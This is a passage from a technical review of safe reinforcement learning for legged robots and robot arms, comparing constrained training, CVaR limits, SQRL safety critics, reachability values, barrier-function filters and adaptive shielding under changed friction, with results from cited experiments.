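To test slipping on a real robot, Wang and colleagues covered foam padding with oil-coated plastic film and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic. They ran the same policy with the follower and with an ordinary joint controller, both commanded to walk at 1 metre per second. With the follower, the robot reached that speed in 0.3 seconds and broke no torque or collision limit. With the ordinary controller, it took one second, and after about eight seconds it slipped badly, exceeded the torque limit and had a joint collision. Fixing the assumed friction coefficient at 0.5, 0.2 and then 0.1 reduced slipping each time and lengthened the effective step. The robot also walked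 on an ice rink and in deep snow, but Wang and colleagues give no trial counts or fall rates for either, so the oiled-film test is better evidence.

### Rare disasters within the average

As the earlier slip-distance example showed, a policy can meet a limit on an average and still have a bad episode. Suppose one policy does 10 euros of damage in every episode, and another does none in 98 episodes out of 100 and 500 euros in each of the other two. Both average 10 euros per episode, so a multiplier would penalise them equally, although the second might destroy an expensive part.

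The usual remedy is to limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst share of episodes, here the worst 5%. The first policy has a CVaR of 10 euros. The second has a CVaR of 200 euros, because its worst five episodes out of 100 cost 500, 500, 0, 0 and 0 euros. Only the first policy would meet a CVaR limit of 50 euros.

Limiting CVaR, the average cost over the worst 5% of episodes, helps much less when the cost only records whether the robot fell. If a fall has a cost of 1 and the robot falls in 2% of episodes, CVaR is 0.4. A CVaR limit of 0.2 requires a fall rate of at most 1%, the same as an ordinary limit of 0.01 on average cost. If the robot falls in more than 5% of episodes, CVaR is 1 whether the fall rate is 6% or 60%, so early improvements don't lower it. CVaR is useful when the cost measures how bad a fall is, for example by the force of the impact.

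To limit CVaR, the program has to predict more than the average future cost. A distributional critic is a value function that predicts a range of percentiles of that cost. When it learns the 95th percentile, for instance, an underestimate counts 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, so the prediction settles where about 5% of outcomes exceed it. The program can average the highest percentiles and use the result in place of J_C in the multiplier update. But data on the worst outcomes is scarce. A batch of 1,000 episodes has only ten in the worst 1%, and may contain no example of the disaster the limit is meant to prevent.

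Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at ANYbotics, which makes the ANYmal robots, used a distributional critic to choose the conditions a robot trains in (*Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, 2026). The critic predicts 32 percentiles of a cost that combines tilting, folded legs and contact between the legs and the terrain. The method averages the two highest percentiles, then trains the robot more often in the terrain and random conditions where this average, and so the risk of serious failure, is high. It leaves the reward and the PPO update unchanged, so it sets no limit on CVaR.

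The researchers trained three policies with each method and had each policy walk a real ANYmal-D over a 25 cm step 100 times. The robot hit its lower leg in 10.7 of every 100 crossings with the new method, 29.0 with a method that favours tasks on which the robot is improving fastest, and 25.7 with standard training. On stairs, an ANYmal-X hit its lower leg in 33 of 50 trials with the standard policy and in none of 50 with the new one. Zero hits in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

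The robot scuffed its feet on the step 29.0 times per 100 crossings, about twice as often as with the learning-progress method (14.3). The safety cost did not include foot contact, so the policy may have shifted some of the contact from the leg to the foot.

It is less clear that focusing on the worst outcomes made the difference. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 93.05% of episodes when the program used the top percentiles and in 90.40% when it used the average of all 32 percentiles. The gap varied by about 3 percentage points between training runs, and Ovinnikov and colleagues do not attribute it to the use of the top percentiles alone.

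### Vision-language-action models

Engineers have also applied constrained training to vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and instructions in ordinary language into robot actions. They usually fine-tune these models on particular tasks and can add limits at that stage.

SafeVLA (2025) trains a policy under cost limits using a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Its designers write safety predicates, conditions that mark behaviour as unsafe, and build scenes that tend to provoke such behaviour. They then turn the predicates into costs, each with its own limit. The costs therefore record whether the robot's behaviour meets a designer's definition of unsafe, which need not correspond to a physical quantity such as slip distance or motor heat.

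*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective, and that nothing enforces a boundary once the robot is in use. It proposes adding explicit constraints then, without retraining the model. *SafeDojo* (2026) addresses the danger of the training itself. It keeps the CMDP but trains on imagined episodes from a world model, a network that predicts what would happen after each action, so the robot doesn't have to make mistakes in the real world. The imagined costs can be no more accurate than the world model's predictions.

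*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a safety critic to estimate whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state, instead of using a multiplier on expected total cost. It argues that such a multiplier tends to leave either some violations or an overcautious robot. Training improves the task reward where the robot can still avoid unsafe states and teaches recovery near them. This prevents extra reward from offsetting extra danger, which can happen with a fixed penalty. Across five navigation and manipulation benchmarks, the method reduced total safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13.

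*ShieldVLA* also replaces hand-written cost labels with scores from a vision-language model that follows a written rubric. This makes it much easier to label large numbers of images. The method may work less well for slipping and pushing, because a camera image of a robot leaning on a fixed cabinet, for example, doesn't show how hot the motors are.

### Breaking the limit while learning

Most of these methods meet the limit only towards the end of training, if they meet it at all. A multiplier rises because the robot has exceeded the limit, and a penalty method learns from violations that have already happened. Lee and colleagues say that violations during training are inevitable because the robot has to explore.

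Some training programs allow more violations at the start. Lee and colleagues began with a low penalty weight and raised it gradually, because strict enforcement early in training made the policy settle too soon on poor behaviour. Chane-Sane and colleagues likewise raised p_max from 0.05 to 0.25 for most of their constraints. The robot learned nothing when they enforced every constraint at full strength from the beginning.

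Even a method that never exceeded its limit could do a lot of damage on a real robot. Ovinnikov and colleagues trained each simulated ANYmal-D policy for about 590 million steps. At 50 steps per second, that is about 137 days of continuous walking, or 295,000 episodes of 40 seconds. At a constant 0.05 falls per episode, the robot would fall almost 15,000 times during training.

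## Learning to predict failure and reusing the prediction

A robot could avoid many of those falls if it could predict which actions lead to one, but it needs examples of falls to learn the prediction. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) collected these examples in a source task where failure is tolerable, then reused the prediction in a target task where failure is not. They called their method safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL). Song and colleagues proposed transferring a value function in this way two years later. Their proposal is not quite the same, because SQRL learns from yes/no failure labels instead of physical work, but SQRL tests the central idea.

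### Pre-training where failure is cheap

In the source task, the robot learns an ordinary policy with SAC and a safety critic that estimates the risk of future failure. The only safety information is a label I(s), which is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped its object and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. Nobody has to specify in advance which postures or joint speeds are dangerous.

The critic learns from a safety version of the Bellman equation:

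Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) γ E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

If the robot has already failed, the value is 1. Otherwise, it is the discounted average value of the next state-action pair (s′, a′). With a discount of 0.7, an action that is certain to make the robot fall at the next step has a value of 0.7, and the action before it has a value of 0.49.

The critic then restricts the policy. The designer sets a threshold ε, and the program masks any action that scores above it, meaning it gives that action zero probability. In practice, the program samples several candidate actions from the policy, discards those that score above ε and chooses among the rest. If every candidate scores above ε, the robot takes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, this was usually a movement that steadied the robot but earned little reward for the rest of the episode.

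During pre-training, the program is more likely to select actions that score just below the threshold. The critic learns from these actions where safe behaviour ends, which it could not learn if the robot always stayed far from danger.

### Why the critic learns from the masked policy

The risk of an action depends on what the robot does afterwards. Suppose a robot takes a careful step and lands steadily. It might then fall 60% of the time if it moves at random, but 2% of the time if it continues carefully. A critic trained on the random movements would score the careful step as dangerous and mask it.

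SAC normally learns from all stored experience, including poor early attempts. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore collect new episodes with the masked policy and train the critic on these, kept in a separate, smaller store. The critic then estimates the risk of taking an action and afterwards taking only actions that it rates as safe enough.

Training the critic is circular because the critic determines the mask, which in turn determines the critic's data. Early in training, the critic overestimates risk and would reject most safe actions. As a compromise, the program collects episodes with the masked policy but draws the next action a′ in the Bellman update from the unmasked one. The critic's estimate therefore doesn't exactly match either policy, but it should err towards caution if the unmasked policy takes more risks.

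### Fine-tuning on the target task

The robot starts the target task with the pre-trained policy and critic. The mask restricts the robot from the first step, whereas a limit enforced only through a multiplier often takes effect later in learning.

The program also adds a Lagrange term, ν(ε − Q_safe), to the policy's score, whose multiplier ν works as in ordinary constrained training. This term teaches the policy to propose actions that will pass the safety check. Without it, the policy might propose so many risky actions that the program found no acceptable candidate. The fine-tuning procedure that Srinivasan and colleagues list updates the policy and the multipliers but not the critic, so a fall in the target task would not correct the critic's mistake that allowed it.

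### Tests in simulation

In the simplest of three simulated tasks, an agent had to reach a goal on a flat map despite random noise in its movements. It could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. With SQRL, it fell into a pit about 1% of the time during fine-tuning.

The second task used Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, which learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then at 0.4. With the critic, it fell about 5% of the time while learning the faster gait, about a third as often as with plain SAC and the same pre-training. Fine-tuning lasted 500,000 steps, with at most 500 steps per episode, so if the 5% refers to episodes, the robot fell at least 50 times. This is a large improvement but still a lot of falls for a real robot. The robot also learned faster and more steadily with the critic, because fewer episodes ended early.

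In the third task, a five-fingered hand rotated a cube a quarter turn in pre-training and an extra eighth of a turn in fine-tuning. The hand dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but plain SAC was better at rotating it. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to an overly cautious critic.

These target tasks changed the goal while the physics stayed the same. In a further Minitaur test, the researchers also changed the physics, raising the foot friction from 1 to 1.25. More grip makes slipping less likely, so the test provides no evidence that the critic would work on a slippery floor. They also trained Minitaur with random friction and masses and report that it learned safely, but they ran no trials on a physical robot.

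*Learning on Safe Value Functions* (Tseng, 2021), a student project, applied a similar approach to two simpler simulated problems. The agent first learned only to avoid failure, then transferred its policy and value function to a new task. If it found no safe action in the new task, the program recorded an imaginary failure without carrying out the risky action. The agent never failed on the first problem, a hovering craft, and failed 33 times less often on the second, balancing a pendulum. The physics was again the same in both stages.

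### What the discount hides

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested whether the threshold controls how much risk the agent takes. The agent walked around the lava pits when the threshold was 0.05 and crossed the bridge when it was 0.2. They describe 0.2 as a maximum probability of failure, but the critic's score also depends on when the failure would happen.

| Steps until a certain fall | Score at γ = 0.7 | Score at γ = 0.99 |
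|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

With SQRL's default discount of 0.7, an action that makes a fall certain in five steps scores 0.17, the same as an action with a 24% chance of an immediate fall, and passes a threshold of 0.2. With the default threshold of 0.1, an action that makes a fall certain passes if the fall is seven or more steps away. For a robot that acts 50 times per second, the critic would reject the action only in the last 0.12 seconds before the fall, when a robot that has started to slide may be past recovery.

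The navigation task used a discount factor of 0.65. A threshold of 0.2 therefore blocks falls that are certain to happen up to three steps ahead, and a threshold of 0.05 blocks them up to six. The stricter threshold made the agent both look further ahead and accept less risk, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Small risks that persist are also hard to handle with a discounted score. Suppose a robot has a 0.5% chance of falling at every step, whatever it does. At a discount of 0.7, its actions score about 0.012, far below the default threshold, yet it would fall in about 92% of 500-step episodes. At a discount of 0.99, they would score about 0.33, and the critic would reject every action. A low discount lets the robot keep moving, but the threshold then doesn't indicate how often it will fall in an episode.

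### The guarantee and the unfamiliar floor

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the discounted probability of failure stays below ε for every policy the robot tries during fine-tuning. The proof rests on four assumptions:

- The critic's estimate of risk is correct for every state and action in its experience.
- If an action can lead straight to failure, it does so with a probability greater than ε.
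- The pre-training data cover all the states and actions that the robot meets in the target task.
- In every safe state, at least one action has some chance of leading to another safe state.

They make these assumptions only for the proof, not in the experiments. The second assumption rules out small risks of immediate failure, such as a 2% chance of falling when the threshold is 10%, but walking robots face such risks on many floors.

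An unfamiliar floor violates the third assumption. When the feet start to slide, the robot's readings may be unlike anything in the pre-training data, so the critic has to extrapolate. Before the first slip, the readings may look familiar. A light leg tilted 20 degrees from vertical needs a friction coefficient of at least about 0.36 to avoid slipping. If the robot pre-trained on a floor with a coefficient of 0.8, this stride was always safe, so the critic gives it a low risk score. It would give the stride the same score on a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, where the foot would slip.

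In that case the first assumption also fails, because the critic's definition of risk uses the physics of the source task, so its estimate was correct only for the source floor. The theorem therefore supports transfer to a new goal on the same floor, but not to a new floor.

### Storing the worst margin instead

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, measures how close the robot will come to failure instead of how likely it is to fail. The designer defines a margin ℓ(s) that is positive while the robot is safe and negative once it has failed. For a walking robot, it could be the height of the body above the level that counts as a fall. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible:

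V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Suppose the robot's body is 30 cm above the fall level, and the best the robot can do is stumble to 4 cm above that level and recover. The value is then 4 cm. If even the best actions would leave the body 10 cm below the fall level, the value is −10 cm, although the robot is still upright. A value of zero therefore separates states where the robot can still avoid a fall from those where it can't, and the designer doesn't have to choose a probability threshold.

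This value also avoids the pessimism that SQRL's masked data was meant to prevent, because it is based on the best action available at each step. A poor policy therefore doesn't make a recoverable state seem unrecoverable. Unlike a fall label, the value distinguishes a deep stumble from a shallow one. However, it reflects only the worst moment, so it is the same for one deep stumble as for ten equally deep ones.

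The equation above also leaves out chance. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robust form in which an imaginary opponent chooses the worst disturbance. For a walking robot, the opponent could choose the lowest friction in a set range, and a positive value would mean that the robot could stay upright at any friction in that range. Other versions average over possible outcomes, which can make a risky action look safe. If an action has a 90% chance of keeping the margin at 30 cm and a 10% chance of ending at −10 cm, the average is 26 cm, even though the robot has a one-in-ten chance of falling.

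### Making the margin learnable

Engineers traditionally compute reachability values on a grid of states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of measurements. Naik and colleagues' robot observed 45 numbers, so a grid with just ten values for each would have 10⁴⁵ cells. A neural network can replace the grid, but it is hard to train on the equation directly. If a robot stands still with a margin of 30 cm, the equation becomes V = min{30, V}. Any value up to 30 satisfies this, so training would not correct a network that started with an estimate of −50.

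Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues solved this in 2019 by adding a discount, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

The first term pulls the value towards the current margin, so the only solution for the standing robot is 30 cm. The update becomes a contraction, meaning each round multiplies the largest possible error by at most γ.

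The discount again weakens warnings of distant falls. Suppose the body will stay 30 cm above the fall level for n steps, then drop to 10 cm below it and remain there. The correct value is −10 cm, but the discounted value is 30 − 40γⁿ cm. At γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about −8 cm when the fall is five steps away, but it becomes positive, wrongly indicating that the robot is safe, when the fall is 29 or more steps away. At γ = 0.9, it is already positive when the fall is three steps away. Programs therefore raise γ towards 1 during training.

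*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) likewise argues that some discounted versions change what the value means. It proposes an update that keeps the boundary at zero, and its results in numerical experiments closely match conventional solutions.

Learning the value also takes a lot of data. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that this is a difficulty when a robot must stay safe with a limited number of attempts. This is a reason to learn the value first in simulation or on another source task, provided it remains accurate after the transfer.

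### Predicting falls on a humanoid

Chen and colleagues tested how early a learned value could predict that a Unitree G1 humanoid robot would lose its balance. The value predicts the worst margin under the robot's existing policy, not under the best possible actions.

With the discounted equation, each update carries information about a fall back by only one step. Chen and colleagues instead look ahead a random number of steps, about 100 on average before they cap the range, and take the worst margin over those steps. They use the network's prediction for what happens afterward, but leave it out more often when they have looked further ahead.

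In simulation on flat ground, Chen and colleagues' method gave 99.98% of the longest possible warning time before a fall, compared with 22.05% for the discounted equation. Their method classified 0.21% of the states that led to a fall as safe, while the discounted equation did so for 49.31%. On slopes and stairs, the rates were 6.49% and 59.68%. They trained their network for only 2,000 updates, which favours a method that learns quickly, so the gap might narrow with longer training.

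Chen and colleagues then recorded a real G1 while pushing it and applied the simulation-trained values to the recordings. Their method gave 80.9% of the possible warning time and classified 20.3% of the states that led to a loss of balance as safe. A version that looked only about two steps ahead did slightly better, with 84.3% and 18.8%. They suggest that long predictions are less reliable with noisy real sensors. When they threw balls at the robot, looking further ahead worked better, probably because motion-capture cameras tracked each ball along a predictable path.

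An error rate of about one in five seriously limits the use of these values to prevent falls. The tests also involved only monitoring, so nothing took over when the warning came, and they did not measure whether the robot could have recovered.

### Reachability inside a world model

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are easy to see but hard to express as a distance. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a method that learns the safety margin from labelled camera images. A world model compresses the images into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and predicts how each action would change that state. A classifier marks latent states as safe or failed, and the reachability value is learned from episodes simulated by the world model. At each step, the robot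 follows its ordinary policy unless the predicted value falls below a threshold, in which case it follows a safety policy.

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one example, the value indicated that the situation was unrecoverable at step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, and they were down at step 28.

Nakamura and colleagues compared their method with an adapted SQRL critic that used the same world model and failure classifier. Each method had 50 trials:

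| Method | Lifted safely | Knocked a block over | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability value | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The arm knocked a block over in 10 trials with the reachability value, and in 14 and 11 with the two SQRL thresholds. These counts are too close to show that the reachability value prevents more failures. The difference in task completion was clearer, because the stricter SQRL threshold stopped the arm from finishing most of its attempts. The reachability filter also needed a tuned threshold of 0.4 instead of the theoretical zero, and Nakamura and colleagues report only one setting.

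A real Franka arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data contained 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which a person deliberately spilled sweets. A policy that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag spilled something in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four runs, it spilled a single sweet.

Nakamura and colleagues then replayed an unsafe lift with different bags. The filter still prevented spills with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&Ms, whose bags were stiffer and whose sweets had different weights. With one of them, the filter began to intervene but could not stop the spill. These few demonstrations suggest that a filter can still work when the appearance changes but fail when the physics does. A new floor could cause the same problem, especially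 if it looks like the old one.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

A world model can also make unfamiliar hazards look harmless. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car driving into a danger zone that was missing from the training data. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, which would not trigger the filter.

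Their remedy is to count unfamiliar situations as failures. Several networks predict the next latent state, and their disagreement u serves as a measure of how little the model knows. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ (ε_u − u) }

where z is the latent state, ε_u is the largest acceptable disagreement and κ is a scaling factor. The margin becomes negative if the robot either fails or enters a situation where the predictions disagree too much. Seo and colleagues set ε_u with recordings that they kept out of training, so that few familiar situations trigger it.

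They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41% of trials without a filter, in 30% with the earlier latent filter and in 20% with the new one. The new filter left 8% of trials unfinished, compared with 1% for the earlier filter, and overrode about 38% of actions, compared with 7%. On a real arm playing Jenga, the new filter also reduced failures when the researchers replayed 50 sequences that had toppled the tower.

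This could help a walking robot if an unfamiliar floor produced unfamiliar readings, but on ice the networks' predictions would agree until the foot slipped. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance appears while it works, which excludes a sudden patch of ice.

*AnySafe* (2025) broadens what a single safety value can cover by letting a user supply an image that changes what counts as failure while the robot is in use. This could spare engineers from training a separate value for each hazard, but it does not change the physics.

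In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one reachability critic and one safety policy on four simulated two-armed robots, then used them on a fifth without further training. The resulting safety filter reduced collisions on the new robot, and training on four bodies worked better than training on one. The transfer had to cope with a physical difference, because a command that is safe for a short arm can make a long one collide. But the critic received the arm's structure and the position, orientation and speed of every link as inputs. An engineer can get a robot's geometry from its design files, whereas a walking robot would have to estimate the friction of a new floor before its critic could use it.

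## Checking each action before it is executed

A robot can also check an action by using a model of motion to predict the next state, then measuring how safe that state is. SQRL instead masks actions with a critic trained on past failures, so its risk scores depend on the floor where those failures happened. The model-based check can work on a floor where the robot has never fallen if the model has the right friction.

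### Control barrier functions

Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive while the robot is safe and negative otherwise. For a robot that must not hit a wall, h could be its distance from the wall. In the discrete-time form given by Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, the filter allows an action only if

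h(x′) ≥ (1 − β) h(x)

Here x is the current state, x′ is the predicted next state, and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the largest fraction of the margin the robot may use up in one step. With β = 0.2, a robot 1 m from the wall must still be at least 0.8 m away after its next step, so the filter shortens a proposed step of 0.5 m to 0.2 m. The step after that can be at most 0.16 m, and the robot can keep approaching the wall without touching it. With β = 1, the robot could move all the way to the wall in one step.

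The filter changes the policy's action as little as possible:

minimise over u: ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to h(x′) ≥ (1 − β) h(x)

This is a projection onto the set of allowed actions. If the policy's own action is allowed, the filter leaves it alone.

A robot that starts in a safe state stays safe if the model is correct and every safe state has at least one allowed action. This guarantee is stronger than a CMDP limit because it applies at every step rather than to an average. *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids*, a 2025 study that uses the same discrete form, notes that the condition applies only when the controller samples the state, so a violation between samples could go unnoticed.

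Distance alone is a poor choice of h for a fast robot, because the robot needs room to brake. At 2 metres per second, a wheeled robot needs at least v²/(2μg) to stop, which is about 0.25 m at a friction coefficient of 0.8 and 2.04 m at 0.1. If the robot is 1 m from the wall on the slippery floor, it will hit the wall even though h is still 1. Subtracting the braking distance from h solves this, but h then depends on friction. On the slippery floor, a filter that assumed a coefficient of 0.8 would calculate a margin of about 0.75 m when the true margin was about −1.04 m.

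The reachability value from the previous section could also serve as h, since it is positive only where the robot can still avoid failure. However, Chen and colleagues point out that training a neural network as a barrier usually enforces the condition only at sampled states. An engineer would need to verify the states in between before claiming a guarantee.

Another weakness is that making the smallest correction now can lead to larger ones later. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a network to estimate how much future correction each state will require, and let their filter intervene early when that would reduce the total. In simulations of a drone flying past two obstacles, this roughly halved the total correction over 100 starting positions. The filter enforces the barrier condition whatever the network predicts, so a prediction error can cause unnecessary corrections but can't make the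 filter accept a forbidden action.

### Foot placement on the Digit humanoid

In walking, the choice of the next foothold matters more than most individual motor commands. Paredes and Hereid (2026) put a barrier condition on that choice in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*. They used PPO to train policies for Digit, a humanoid robot, in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The policy chooses where the swinging foot should land and how far the torso should lean, and a conventional controller calculates the motor torques 1,000 times per second.

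The filter treats the robot as an inverted pendulum with its mass at a constant height above the standing foot. With a fixed step time of 0.35 seconds, this model gives the body's position at the end of the next step as

p′ = aL − cu

where L is the angular momentum about the standing foot, u is the position of the new foothold relative to the body, and a and c are constants. Because the prediction is linear in u, each limit on position allows a simple range of footholds. The filter only has to move the policy's choice to the nearest allowed point, which takes very little computation.

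Paredes and Hereid limited four things:

- The feet had to land at least 8 cm apart sideways, to prevent the legs from crossing.
- The body's sideways energy had to stay too low to carry it over the standing foot.
- The body could move at most 70 cm forwards or backwards, and 50 cm sideways, from the standing foot.
- The forward speed had to stay below about 1.5 metres per second.

The energy limit is the closest of these to a balance constraint. If the body is 1 m high and 10 cm to the side of the standing foot, it has enough energy to pass over the foot when it drifts towards it faster than about 0.31 metres per second. In one trial without the limit, a push gave the body more energy than it needed to pass over the foot, and the legs collided.

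The penalty for unsafe footholds during training uses the same barrier condition as the filter, and it grows exponentially with the predicted violation. Paredes and Hereid tested policies trained with and without this penalty, each with the filter on and off. The robot walked on flat ground while the simulator pushed it forwards and sideways with 300 N in each direction for 0.4 seconds at a time. The violation score is the total distance by which the feet fell short of the 8 cm limit at landing, divided by the total for the worst policy.

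| Training | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| With safety shaping | 0.13 | 0 |

Safety shaping moved the normal footholds further apart, while the unguided policy kept its feet close to the limit for most of the gait. The filter alone left some violations because the low-level controller did not always place the foot exactly where the filter specified, and a narrow gait has no room for that error. With both shaping and the filter, the robot had no measured violation in the reported trial, but its sideways speed swung more widely and took longer to settle.

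*CBF-RL* (2025) argues that a policy relying on a runtime filter may never learn to respect the constraint. It therefore trains a humanoid with filtered actions and safety rewards so that it can climb stairs without the filter. On Digit, reward shaping accounted for most of the reduction in violations, but 13% of the original violation remained without the filter.

The scores measure foot separation in one simulated disturbance scenario and do not compare how often the robot fell. The barrier functions do not limit foot slip or body height, and the filter does not change the torso command. The low-level controller keeps its planned forces inside a friction cone, but the pendulum model assumes that the standing foot stays still. On ice, that foot could slide during the step, and the filter would then have checked the foothold against the wrong prediction.

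### A model that adjusts to hidden physics

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by updating the prediction model while the robot moves. The shield infers a compact description of the robot's dynamics from recent motion, so it doesn't need the friction or mass as inputs.

The model is a function encoder, a set of neural networks whose weighted sum predicts the next state:

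ŝ′ = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + b_k g_k(s, a)

Kwon and colleagues train the networks g₁ to g_k in advance on 1,000 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps each, whose hidden parameters vary. In a new episode, the program keeps the networks fixed and changes only the coefficients b₁ to b_k, fitting them to the observed transitions by least squares. This is fast because it only requires inverting a small k × k matrix.

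For example, suppose one network predicts a slide of 2 cm after a braking command and another predicts 10 cm. If coefficients of 0.25 and 0.75 fit the recent transitions best, the combined prediction is 8 cm. The coefficients need not correspond to friction and mass separately, much like the eight numbers in Rapid Motor Adaptation. The policy also receives them as inputs, so it can adapt without further training.

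At each step, the program checks how far the robot is from the nearest hazard. If the distance is large enough, the policy acts without further checks. Otherwise, the policy proposes several actions, and the function encoder predicts the next state for each one.

The shield then subtracts a margin for prediction error. It calculates this margin with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. With 100 past errors and an allowed failure rate δ of 2%, the margin Γ is the 99th smallest error. If the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the next error has at least a 98% chance of being no larger than Γ.

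Errors from a moving robot usually aren't exchangeable, because each state depends on the previous one. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version, which adjusts the margin as new errors arrive. They collect errors for the first 100 steps of each episode before applying it, so the robot has no calibrated margin when it has the least data about the new physics. A walking robot that acted 50 times per second would go without a calibrated margin for its first two seconds.

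For obstacle avoidance, the score for a candidate action is

score = predicted distance − required distance − 2Γ

The check subtracts the margin Γ twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle may both be wrong. If the predicted distance exceeds the required distance by 12 cm and Γ is 4 cm, the score is 4 cm and the action passes. If the excess is only 6 cm, the score is −2 cm and the action fails.

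If any candidates pass, the shield picks one at random from those with the highest scores. A barrier filter instead projects the policy's choice onto the closest allowed action. The shield's score requires only that the next state be safe, like a barrier condition with β = 1, so the robot may use up its remaining margin in one step.

Kwon and colleagues combine the shield with a change to training. They add a term between −1 and 0 to the policy's estimated reward, which is lower for actions in regions where the expected future cost is higher. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, this term cannot grow without limit.

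### Tests with changed friction and mass

The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. Two simple robots, Point and Car, had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or follow a circle without entering forbidden areas or getting too close to hazards. Kwon and colleagues trained three policies per method, each for 2 million steps, and tested each policy over 100 episodes.

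Gravity, damping, mass, inertia and friction changed between episodes. During training, the simulator multiplied their normal values by factors from 0.3 to 1.7. The test used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, and added more obstacles. The comparison methods received the true values as inputs, while the shielded robot had to infer them.

Giving the rival methods the physics parameters did not make them safe. In a separate comparison with the Point robot, their total cost rose from 18.0 to 38.4 when the physics changed between episodes, even though they received the new values. A policy may have the information that the floor is slippery but not have learned how to move safely on it.

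Kwon and colleagues report that shielding combined with safety-regularised training gave a consistently good trade-off between reward and violations in the unfamiliar test settings. Some rival methods also had low violation rates but earned much less reward. The more detailed training results are less clear. With ten candidate actions, the combined method had fewer violations than its base algorithm on four of the eight robot-task pairs and more on the other four. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 50 did not steadily improve safety. Kwon and colleagues attribute this mainly to prediction errors, and generating more candidates doesn't help if the model's predictions are wrong for all of them.

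The shield ran its full check on 7.3% to 29.1% of steps, depending on the task. These are the steps where the robot came close enough to a hazard to need the check, whether or not the shield then blocked the action. For Point, the combined method increased the run time per episode by about 5% on the circle task (from 2.49 to 2.61 seconds) and by about 45% on the pushing task (from 3.48 to 5.03 seconds).

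Kwon and colleagues also tested the shield on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied 14 hidden parameters, including friction and the lengths of body parts, and described the resulting dynamics with five coefficients. The shield again improved the trade-off between reward and violations. However, the constraint was a speed limit, so the test shows that the model can represent legged motion but not that the shield can prevent falls.

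### What the theorem allows

Kwon and colleagues prove a bound on the long-run share of unsafe steps:

share of unsafe steps ≤ δ + ε̄(1 − δ)

The first term, δ, covers prediction errors larger than the margin. The remaining term depends on ε̄, the long-run share of steps on which no action passes the check. If an action always passes, ε̄ is 0 and at most 2% of steps are unsafe with the default setting. The bound rises to 11.8% if no action passes on 10% of steps, and to 100% if no action ever passes.

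The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a safe action will exist. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would require complete knowledge of the dynamics. The proof also assumes that the adaptive margin stays calibrated and that the program samples enough candidates to find a safe action when there is one.

Even with ε̄ = 0, the default bound is far too loose for falls. A 2% chance of falling at each step would mean a fall every 50 steps on average, or once per second for a robot that acts 50 times per second. For the bound to guarantee at most one fall per hundred episodes of 500 steps, δ would have to be about 0.002%. Ordinary conformal prediction would then need about 50,000 past errors to set a finite margin, or roughly 17 minutes of walking at that rate. The actual fall rate could be much lower than the bound because many prediction errors don't cause a fall, but the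 theorem doesn't show how much lower.

### Why falling is harder than avoiding an obstacle

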